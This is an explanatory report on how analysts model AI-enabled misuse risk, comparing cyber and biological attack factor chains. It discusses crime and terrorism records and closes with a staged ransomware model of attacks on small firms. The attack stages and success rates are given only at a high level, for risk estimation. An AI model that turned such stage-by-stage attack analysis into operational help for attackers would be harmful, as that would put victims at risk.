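# How risk models of AI misuse differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks

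## How a chain of factors turns attempts into expected harm

People misuse an AI system when they use it to cause harm on purpose. The leading AI developers watch for cyberattacks and biological attacks in particular. In a cyberattack, someone breaks into or disables computer systems, often for money. In a biological attack, someone uses a disease-causing organism or a toxin as a weapon. To estimate how much AI adds to either danger, analysts usually build a factor chain, in which they multiply estimates of the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed and the average harm per success. These estimates are better founded for cyberattacks because cybercrime happens every day, while very few people have ever attempted a mass-casualty biological attack and almost none have succeeded.

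*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government study that split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the results. Cybersecurity has a similar method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which splits a loss into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the damage. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now calls on AI developers to model and estimate large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means.

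### The basic formula

In its simplest form the chain has three factors:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × success probability × harm per success

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. An attempt is one effort by a person or group to carry out a given kind of attack, and it succeeds if it passes every stage needed to cause harm. Harm per success is the damage that one successful attack does, measured in money or deaths. Expected harm is an average that weights rare, large events by their probability, so an expected harm of $100 million a year does not mean that anyone loses $100 million in a typical year. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this calculation for both cyber and biological misuse and add up the results for different types of attack.

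The chance of harm depends on the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of a single interaction with an AI system causing harm can be very low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. If one interaction in a million causes harm and users have ten million interactions a year, the analyst should expect ten harmful ones a year.

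Each factor can be split further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes, because AI might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. Smaller factors are easier to estimate and to match to a test of what an AI system can do. But every split also requires the modeller to specify particular ways of carrying out the attack, and the modeller will miss some. Two experts may also picture different attacks while they estimate neighbouring factors, in which case multiplying their estimates gives a result that matches neither attack.

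### Why stage probabilities are conditional

Modellers usually split the probability of success into more parts than any other factor. An intruder has to get into a network, gain control of enough of it and then do the damage, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. The probability of success is therefore the product of the stage probabilities, and it falls quickly as stages are added. If each stage succeeds half the time, a five-stage attempt has about a 3% chance of success and a ten-stage attempt about 0.1%.

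This works only if each stage probability is conditional on success at the stages before it. Suppose that half of all attackers have the skill to pass the first stage and half have the skill to pass the second. Multiplying the two gives 25%. If the same skilled people pass both, however, the right answer is 50%, because everyone who gets through the first stage also gets through the second. Written out, with the bar meaning "given", the rule is:

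P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

This is the chain rule of probability, and it requires no assumption that the stages are independent. The difficulty moves to whoever supplies the numbers. An expert has to say how often attackers who have come this far pass the next stage, which is a different question from how hard that stage is for attackers in general. Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models skip this step and treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. (Where an attacker can choose among several routes through a stage, that stage needs a further calculation of its own.)

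Multiplication also magnifies small differences. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) illustrates the arithmetic with data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five biosecurity planning tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Walsh used the accuracy scores as stand-ins for the probabilities of success at five stages. The product averaged 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it, so for an assumed harm of 100,000 deaths, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,700. An increase of about 28% at each stage is enough to produce this gap. But OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so much of the increase could be due to chance. A written plan is also a poor proxy for carrying one out.

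### Baseline and uplift

Criminals managed without AI for decades, so the total harm from cybercrime reveals little about what AI contributes. Analysts make two estimates instead. The baseline describes a world in which attackers lack the AI capability in question, and the uplift is the change that AI help brings about, either in one factor or in the whole estimate:

added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product at baseline)

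The baseline is itself an estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define theirs as a world in which attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. They could estimate it largely from statistics for the preceding two or three years, before AI had spread widely among attackers. Once most attackers use AI, no new statistics will describe the world without it, so the baseline will become outdated. Some developers don't specify a baseline. Anterola and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities is defined relative to a world "without generative AI", whereas OpenAI's thresholds from the same year have no stated baseline.

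AI can increase any of the three factors. It can help a fraudster send more messages (attempts), write malware that gets past more defences (success probability) or pick out victims who can pay a larger ransom (harm per success). Doubling any one factor doubles expected harm, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. Murray and colleagues report volume uplift, the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it, separately from efficacy uplift, the same ratio for success probability. Across their nine cyber scenarios, no single factor consistently drove the change in expected harm. That finding deserves only modest weight because most of the estimates behind it came from a language model role-playing various cybersecurity experts.

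The factors can also influence one another. A higher success probability may attract more attackers, a link that Murray and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of their model. But in biology, Walsh remarks, a more severe disease may provoke a stronger public health response, which would reduce the harm.

### Two chains with the same total

An invented example shows how much a single figure for expected harm can hide.

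| | Cyber chain | Biological chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 a year | 1 a century |
| Success probability | 1% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Successes | 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Expected harm | $100 million a year | $100 million a year |

Losses in the cyber chain come to roughly $100 million every year, while losses in the biological chain are zero in almost every year and $100 billion in one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wanted analysts to present a whole curve, with a probability for each level of damage. Their objection is strongest where harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total.

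The two chains also differ in what happens when the analyst makes a mistake. Suppose the true success probability in the cyber chain is 2%, not the estimated 1%. Then 2,000 attacks succeed in a year instead of 1,000. Chance alone would move a count of 1,000 by only about 30 either way, so anyone who keeps a tally of victims will notice the error within months. The tally is a better check on the product than on the separate factors, because 50,000 attempts at 2% would also yield 1,000 successes, and failed attempts often leave no public trace.

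Suppose that attempts in the biological chain come once a decade instead of once a century, so that the true expected harm is $1 billion a year, ten times the estimate. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing no successful attack in thirty years is 97% under the original estimate and 74% under the true one, so thirty years without a success would hardly distinguish between them. Rejecting the higher figure at the conventional 95% level would take about 300 years without a success, and both medicine and terrorism would change in that time. Failed attempts would give an earlier warning if somebody detected them. An error in the harm per success would stay hidden until the first success, and even then there would be only one case to learn from.

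Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical model has an advantage over a verbal one because observations can prove it wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly loss figures show no such rise, its builders know they have to revise it. This is right for the cyber chain but mostly wishful for the biological one. They also correctly note that the recent absence of biological attacks puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Thirty years without a successful attack rule out, at the same 95% level, only rates above about one success in ten years. At $100 billion per successful attack, expected harm could still be as high as $10 billion a year, a hundred times the estimate in the table.

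### Four sources for the value of a factor

Experience may never correct a biological estimate, so the source of its numbers matters a great deal. There are four possible sources, and the most direct is a count of the events themselves. Much of the cyber baseline comes from such counts, in police reports, insurance claims and records of data breaches. Biological estimates also use some counts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, multiplies six factors to calculate expected deaths per year. The first is the number of people with relevant training and enough money, which is estimated starting from official statistics on university degrees.

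Researchers also run experiments, in which they stage part of an attack, or a harmless substitute for it, and measure how often people or AI systems succeed. Some use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can test attack skills repeatedly. Others run human uplift trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one that compared novices using several AI models with novices using only ordinary internet search on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Experiments can help researchers estimate the success rate for a stage that has no records, but they measure volunteers on a substitute task, so someone still has to judge how far the results apply to real attackers.

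When analysts can't count or stage an event, they can use a reference class, which is a set of comparable past events. Righetti, for instance, uses the death tolls of natural pandemics to estimate how many people a deliberately started epidemic might kill. Although the pandemics are real events, treating them as comparable to a deliberate epidemic is a judgment.

The last resort is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record of accuracy. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how large language models (LLMs) might change it. Such procedures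 can work well where specialists have experience to draw on. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified, and the expert objected to all three false ones. The test involved only one reviewer, and cybersecurity has many incidents to learn from. Biologists have no comparable set of cases to help them spot a false figure for the success of epidemic attacks.

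Kaplan and Garrick call the result of repeated trials a frequency and reserve "probability" for a state of knowledge, expressed as a numerical degree of belief. The 1% in the cyber chain could be a frequency. The 10% in the biological chain looks like the same kind of number, but with one attempt a century it can only be a probability in their sense. They accepted this because with too little data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

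### Intervals and simulation

Careful analysts give a range for each factor as well as a best guess. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator is well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges do contain it. The ranges are often wide even when they are based on an experiment. Anterola and colleagues point out that if an AI system completes a simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, the exact statistical interval for its true success rate is about 0.03 to 0.56.

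Analysts combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. Thousands of times, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. The middle 90% of the products is the interval for expected harm. Multiplying all the low ends together, and all the high ends together, would exaggerate the spread, because the factors will rarely all be low or all be high at once. For three independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, multiplying the ends gives an uncertainty of a factor of 1,000 either way, whereas a simulation with bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale gives about 54.

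That saving disappears if the errors are correlated. An expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill, so Murray and colleagues take all the factors in each draw from the same expert. A simulation also can't be more reliable than its inputs. Thousands of draws from a guess produce as smooth a curve as thousands of draws from a police database, and the final interval doesn't show which was used. To find out, a reader has to check whether each factor's value rests on counted events, an experiment, a reference class or expert judgment.

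## What the records of cyber and biological attacks contain

Risk models in both domains can draw on some records of past events. In the United States alone, victims filed more than a million complaints about internet crime in 2025. The main public database of terrorist plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons holds 593 events worldwide over 35 years. Fewer than a quarter of them involved a biological agent, and none led to an epidemic. The cyber record is still incomplete, because most victims never report the crime and nobody counts most of the attacks that fail.

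### Complaints to the FBI

The best-known count of cybercrime comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. Victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints rose 17% from 859,532 in 2024, and reported losses rose 26% from $16.6 billion.

Fraud caused most of the reported losses, and breaking into computer systems caused comparatively little. Investment fraud accounted for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. The FBI groups five kinds of crime as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a thief takes over someone's phone number. These five made up about 1% of complaints and 2.5% of reported losses. A model of AI-assisted hacking would have to start from this small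 part of the record, whereas a model that includes AI-written scams could use most of it.

The loss figures for hacking are also the least reliable. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. Victims filed 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls this total artificially low. The total normally leaves out lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as the fees of outside repair firms. Some victims give no loss figure, and IC3 doesn't count cases that victims report to FBI field offices. Using $9,000 as the harm per successful attack would therefore greatly underestimate the harm.

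Not every complaint represents a success for the attacker, either. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that only about 256,000 of the 2024 complaints involved a loss of money. The average loss is $19,000 across all complaints, but $65,000 across those with a loss. The second figure, more than three times the first, is closer to the harm per success used in a factor chain.

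Commercial databases of cyber incidents, which insurers use, mostly contain cases that made the news or that companies had to disclose by law. These tend to cost more than a typical attack on a small business. Lists of exploited software vulnerabilities help defenders decide what to fix first, but their length is a poor guide to the number of attempted attacks, because attackers may use one flaw for a single break-in or for thousands.

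### From $16.6 billion to $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is thirty times the losses victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the FBI total as a lower bound and use $500 billion as their baseline, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

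Much of the gap comes from under-reporting. The head of IC3 put the share of US victims who complained in 2016 at 10% to 12%, and the UK's National Crime Agency has a similar figure of about 14%. The complaints also come mostly from Americans, while the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the US economy. A simple correction for both gives:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

If 90% of victims complained instead of 10%, the same calculation would give $70 billion. The correction also assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, which is doubtful because people who lose more have more reason to complain. It covers only money that went to criminals, not the cost of repairing or defending systems.

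For their main estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues therefore turned to surveys, in which researchers ask a broad sample of people or firms about their losses, whether or not they told the police. The business part of the estimate starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the past year, 43% of the firms had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying these three figures and converting to dollars gives an average loss of about $726 per UK business, including those that weren't harmed. They then multiply by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

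The multiplier of 3 is a judgment that strongly affects the estimate. Firms that noticed any attacks noticed an average of about 20 in the year, but the survey recorded only the cost of the worst one. The world total for businesses would be about $60 billion if only the worst incident were counted, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally costly, which is more than the top of the interval for all cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues sensibly stay near the low end, since one bad incident probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss, but no data support 3 over 2 or 5. They also point out that fewer than 80 large businesses supplied cost figures, so the average may depend on whether the sample included one very large employer.

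The part of the estimate that covers individuals uses a 2020 survey in which Breen and colleagues asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. The average loss was $49 per adult, counting those who lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation, divide by 30% because the six crimes make up about that share of cybercrime against individuals, and scale up to the US population and then the world. This gives worldwide losses to individuals of about $200 billion.

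The calculation divides by a share of 30%, but their list of inputs gives the share as 14% for 2024, and elsewhere they describe a fall from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024. They defend 30% as the share of crimes by number and concede that a share by money might be more accurate. The share by money seems the better choice, since the aim is to estimate a sum of money. If that share is 14%, individual losses come to about $440 billion and the world total to roughly $740 billion, which is still within their interval.

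The last $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and assume that half paid for prevention and half for dealing with incidents, which the business estimate already covers.

The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services, victims' distress and any harm to national security. It includes fraud, partly because criminals often commit it with data stolen in breaches.

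Despite these weaknesses, the estimate is better than most others. Earlier figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what the world would lose if attackers succeeded against every exposed asset, and include no probability of attack. For the third, RAND took about 900 incidents from a commercial database and assumed that every company in an industry loses the same fraction of its revenue as the victims did. In effect, RAND estimated harm but left out the number of attempts and the probability of success. Lukosiute and colleagues add that RAND never meant these figures as actual losses, although people often cite them that way.

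A 20% rise from a base of $500 billion would add $100 billion a year, a level of harm that some AI companies' safety frameworks have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect such a rise in the totals, and the latest FBI figures support their doubt. Reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, but the same growth would have appeared without any extra crime if the share of victims who complain had risen from 10% to 12.6%. A count of reported victims can show that an estimate is wrong only if the share who report stays roughly constant, and that share can't be worked out from the complaints alone.

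### Cyberattacks that fail

The cyber record is weakest on attempted attacks, but the UK survey allows a rough estimate of how often attacks succeed. Firms that noticed any attacks noticed about 20 on average, and 16% of these firms suffered harm. If each harmed firm suffered one harmful attack, about 0.8% of noticed attacks succeeded (0.16 ÷ 20).

The figure of 20 is uncertain, though. The highest answer on the survey was "weekly or more", which Lukosiute and colleagues count as 52 attacks a year, so a firm attacked every hour counts the same as one attacked every week. Firms also can't report attacks they never saw, such as a malicious email deleted by a spam filter, and nobody files a complaint about them. Even with perfect logs, analysts would have to decide whether one message to a thousand employees is one attempt or a thousand.

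Some successful attacks also go unnoticed. The hackers behind Volt Typhoon, a campaign that US officials attribute to the Chinese state, had access to some networks for up to five years before anyone discovered them.

### Databases of biological plots

The nearest equivalent for biology is a database compiled by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the database's 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those used a biological agent, less than one a year worldwide. Most of the others used chemicals. About half of the biological events, including plots, involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Every biological attack or attempted attack in the database since 2011 has used a toxin. Toxins can't spread from person to person, so these cases are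 of little use for estimating the chance of an epidemic.

Righetti reads a slightly different set of these data as 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded (45%). For biological agents, the figures are 26 successes in 130 attempts (20%). Righetti uses these figures as one of several guides to how often would-be attackers overcome practical obstacles such as detection by the police. But the 263 and 26 successes are probably attacks, not acquisitions, because they nearly match the 284 and 28 in Binder's count of attacks and attempted attacks.

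The database's categories support this reading. War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, explained the categories used in an earlier edition. A plot was anything from a group discussing the idea to a failed attempt to acquire an agent, possession meant that the group obtained an agent but didn't use it, and an attack meant any use. The 20% would then be the share of recorded biological events in which someone carried out or attempted an attack. The success rate for acquisition should be higher, because it would also count groups that obtained an agent but never used it and would exclude groups that only discussed the idea.

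*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) covers the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century. Righetti takes 14 cases from it in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. They acquired one in eight of those cases, or 57%. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 29% to 82%. This interval assumes that the 14 cases are typical of all groups with such an interest. They probably aren't, because a group that obtains an agent is more likely to attract attention than one that gives up early.

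### Why acquisition is not mass harm

Two well-known cases show that acquiring a biological agent can fall far short of causing mass harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but its attempts at biological attack failed. It did kill people with a chemical weapon, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to media offices and politicians in the United States, and five people died. Investigators came to suspect a professional anthrax researcher.

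Aum had far more money and staff than a lone attacker would, and the sender of the letters apparently had expert training. Neither killed close to 10,000 people, the minimum Righetti sets for an epidemic. Acquiring the agent is only one stage of an attack. The agent also has to work and reach people, and to cause an epidemic it has to keep spreading after health authorities respond. An analyst who used 57%, or even 20%, as the success probability for a mass-casualty attack would be assuming that every later stage is certain to succeed.

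The 28 biological attacks and attempts in START's database are weak evidence about those later stages. None caused an epidemic, and if all 28 could have, that record would put a 95% upper limit of about 10% on the probability of success. But many of the attackers used toxins, which can't start an epidemic however skilled the attacker is. The number of relevant attempts is therefore much smaller, possibly zero, and the upper limit is correspondingly higher.

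### Plots that never reach the record

Many plots never get into a database. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a toxin. Public sources list about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people in the US intend to use it each year. Police may foil a plot and choose not to publicise it, and US state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they deal with themselves.

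Secrecy need not explain the whole gap of more than thirtyfold. The specialists were guessing at intentions, whereas the public list contains incidents that came to light. The list also looks incomplete. START excludes purely criminal cases from its main database, but it has begun a separate one for them, with 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Binder's percentages imply that about 20 of these involved ricin. If 62% of the ricin cases were in the United States, as with the cases overall, there were about a dozen US ricin cases in roughly a decade. That is more than one a year, several times the 0.3 a year, and all these cases come from public sources.

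The records also depend on how much each country discloses. Binder attributes the large number of Americans in START's database of individual attackers mainly to the openness of US courts. The Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two more in the other 34 years, which probably reflects its choices about disclosure more than the behaviour of terrorists.

Attackers who change their minds are even harder to find. START has identified 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first considered a CBRN attack and dropped the idea, though this is unproven.

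When a database misses failed attempts, the number of attempts and the success probability are distorted more than their product, the expected number of successes. Suppose a database lists 10 attempts, 2 of them successful, but 90 more failed and were never recorded. The true number of attempts is 100, not 10, and the true success probability is 2%, not 20%. Both pairs multiply to 2 successes, so the baseline is right as long as both factors come from the same source. An analyst who takes the 100 attempts from specialists and the 20% from the database will predict 20 successes, ten times too many.

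Failures missing from the database distort estimates of uplift even when the baseline is right. If AI turned one in ten failures into successes, we would estimate 0.8 extra successes from the 8 failures in the database, but 9.8 from the 98 in the full record. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks that spam filters and other defences stop.

### What an empty record rules out

No one is known to have started a deliberate epidemic in the past fifty years, so the biological record contains no case of the outcome that matters most. This is still evidence, and its strength is easy to calculate. If such events happen at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

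P(no events) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper limit on the yearly rate r is the rate at which a record of n years would have a 5% chance of being empty. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n, or 6% a year for a fifty-year record. The table gives the chance of an empty fifty-year record under several true rates.

| True rate of deliberate epidemics | Chance of none in 50 years |
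|---|---|
| 6% a year | 5% |
| 2% a year | 37% |
| 1% a year | 61% |
| 0.1% a year | 95% |

The record counts heavily against a rate of 10% a year but does little to settle whether the true rate is 1% or 0.1%.

A record with no events doesn't determine a best estimate of the annual risk. Dividing events by years gives zero, which isn't a credible forecast. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary year with an event and one without, so 50 years with no events give an estimate of 1 in 52, or about 2% a year. Another standard method, which starts from a different assumption about the rate, gives 1%. The choice of method can double or halve the estimate because the data contribute so little.

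The 6% limit depends on favourable assumptions. Years in which hardly anyone could have carried out such an attack shouldn't count as trials. If private individuals have had the means for only 15 years, the limit rises to 20% a year. Motives also change. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. The record could also be wrong, since a deliberate epidemic might pass for a natural one. Some researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but its origin is still unresolved. Most importantly, nearly all of these years came before capable AI, so they can only put a limit on the baseline risk.

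Under-reporting is a far larger source of error in the cyber record than chance. Chance would typically change the number of ransomware complaints by less than 2%, but the assumed share of victims who complain could be several times too high or too low, and more years of complaints wouldn't correct that error.

However, the record contains no catastrophic cyberattacks, just as it contains no epidemics. In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection, Matthew van der Merwe sets the threshold for a catastrophic attack on the US power grid at a blackout that affects around 100 million people for about a week. The most disruptive recorded cyberattack on a grid fell short of that by about four orders of magnitude. The 3/n limit applies here too, and the millions of ordinary cybercrimes do not tighten it.

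### Misuse reports from AI companies

Unlike police and survey researchers, AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do before an attack succeeds or fails. Some publish accounts of the misuse they find. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, described a cyber-espionage campaign in which AI carried out much of the operation. Lukosiute and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI could increase the harm per successful attack, since the attackers used Claude to find what was valuable in the stolen data.

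A case like this proves that a kind of misuse occurs, but not how often. To work out the number of attempts, a company would have to count separate efforts under a fixed definition and estimate how many it missed. A rise in detected cases might mean more attackers or better detection. Its count would leave out attackers who use a rival's system or run a model on their own computers. The company also seldom learns how an attack ended, so it can't easily estimate the probability of success from its data.

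Victims' complaints cover outcomes better. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, nearly double the average for all complaints. Many of these frauds might have succeeded without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles the harm. Victims are also more likely to recognise a faked voice or video than AI-written malware. No earlier FBI report had a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so there is no trend to examine yet.

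Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching several indirect signs together, including AI-generated code in malware samples, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given type of crime by, say, 20%. This seems the most practical approach, but even for cyberattacks, where the data are better, the result would be an expert judgment rather than a count.

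Company data are further from a count of attempts in biology than in cybersecurity. Righetti mentions that followers of some extremist ideologies that could motivate an epidemic attack have already experimented with AI, but this is evidence of interest rather than of an attempt. Students, researchers and novelists also ask about dangerous diseases, and a company sees only the conversation, not what the person does afterwards. Real plotters are also so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them. Suppose a service has 100 million users and its monitoring wrongly flags one innocent user in a million each year. It would produce 100 false alarms a year, while the public record shows less than one biological attack or attempt a year worldwide. Someone would have to investigate what each flagged user did offline before counting any case as an attempt.

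## A model of ransomware attacks on small firms

There are enough records of cybercrime for analysts to try to quantify every factor in the chain. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, led by the research organisation SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In the baseline, these attacks cost about $102 million a year, a tiny part of the hundreds of billions that all cybercrime costs.

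### Six steps

Murray and colleagues describe a method with six steps. The modellers choose attack scenarios, split each into factors, and estimate every factor for a world without AI. They then pick tests of AI capability that bear on each factor, ask experts how the factor would change as AI improves on the test, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

Types of attacker, target and method can be combined into about 560 scenarios. The modellers kept those that were plausible, had happened often before and gave AI some room to help. The nine survivors are:

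- invoice fraud by amateurs using phishing emails
- data theft with bought passwords
- the theft and sale of login details
- attacks that flood a website with traffic
- ransomware against small firms
- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of a small electricity company
- sabotage of a large electricity company
- espionage by a leading state's best hackers

This selection favours familiar crimes, so an attack that only AI makes possible would probably be missing.

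In the small-firm scenario, the attacker is a group of about ten professionals with about $1 million. It works as an affiliate, renting ransomware from a larger criminal service in exchange for part of the ransom. Its victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group breaks in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copies the firm's data and encrypts its systems. It then demands money both to unlock the systems and to keep the data private.

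With attempts split into actors and attempts per actor, the baseline is:

10 actors × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success probability × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks a year worldwide.

The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to the next. A tactic counts as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. The model leaves out three of the 14 because attackers can manage without them or another stage already covers them. Attackers can carry out some tactics by several routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes that succeed with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is p + q − pq, so two routes at 50% each give 75%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance of success is that of the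 chosen route.

In the model, each stage either succeeds or fails, and a failed attack costs the firm nothing. In practice, an attacker who copies the data but fails to encrypt the systems can still do expensive damage.

### Where the baseline values come from

The table lists every baseline factor. A value is "counted" if it comes almost directly from a record or survey, "inferred" if the modellers calculated it from such figures with added assumptions, and "judged" if they chose it themselves after looking at background facts. Most of the money figures come from Sophos, a security firm that surveys organisations hit by ransomware, and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

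| Factor | Best guess (90% interval) | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 (1–40) | Size of one ransomware service, narrowed by a series of shares | Inferred |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 (75–500) | Staff time per attack, compared with victim numbers | Judged |
| Reconnaissance (finding targets) | 100% | Firms can't stop outsiders scanning them | Judged |
| Resource development (getting tools) | 100% | Happens outside the victim's reach | Judged |
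| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | Patching habits; attackers choose reliable flaws | Judged |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% (20–90%) | About half of companies have advanced detection software | Judged |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% (25–90%) | 34% of medium-sized firms use multi-factor login | Judged |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% (70–95%) | Small firms have few staff to watch for it | Judged |
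| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% (50–80%) | 34% of firms keep a backup cut off from the internet | Judged |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% (75–95%) | 17% of small businesses encrypt their data | Judged |
| Command and control (directing the malware) | 90% (80–100%) | Few small firms restrict outgoing traffic | Judged |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 85% (70–90%) | Few small firms have tools to stop it | Judged |
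| Impact (encrypting systems) | 80% (60–90%) | 58% of backups fail during recovery | Judged |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | Share of negotiations that end in payment, from Chainalysis | Counted |
| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 ($50,000–$400,000) | Sophos payment figure, adjusted, times 30% | Inferred |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | Sophos survey | Counted |

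Statistics inform most of these rows, but only two values come almost straight from data. The modellers used judgement to estimate the probabilities of all nine uncertain stages from initial access to impact, which multiply to 6.4%. No public source reports how often intruders in a small firm's network go on to gain administrator rights, so the modellers look at typical defences and choose a number that seems to fit. For impact, they take the 58% failure rate for backups as a guide to the low end of the range and settle on 80%. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the finished baseline, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing their numbers may have biased the reviewer towards them.

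The estimate of ten actors starts from LockBit, the most active ransomware service in 2022, which had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024. The modellers assume 150 affiliates at each of the three largest services and 50 at each of five others, which makes 700. They treat about 200 of these as ten-person groups. They then keep the 40% that they think attack firms of this size, the 40% that combine encryption with data theft and the 29% that break in through a software flaw:

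200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, rounded to 10

Several of these inputs are uncertain. The modellers cite other sources that found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and using such a figure instead of the second 40% would roughly double the number of groups. They also estimate that about 80 ransomware services exist, but their calculation covers only eight.

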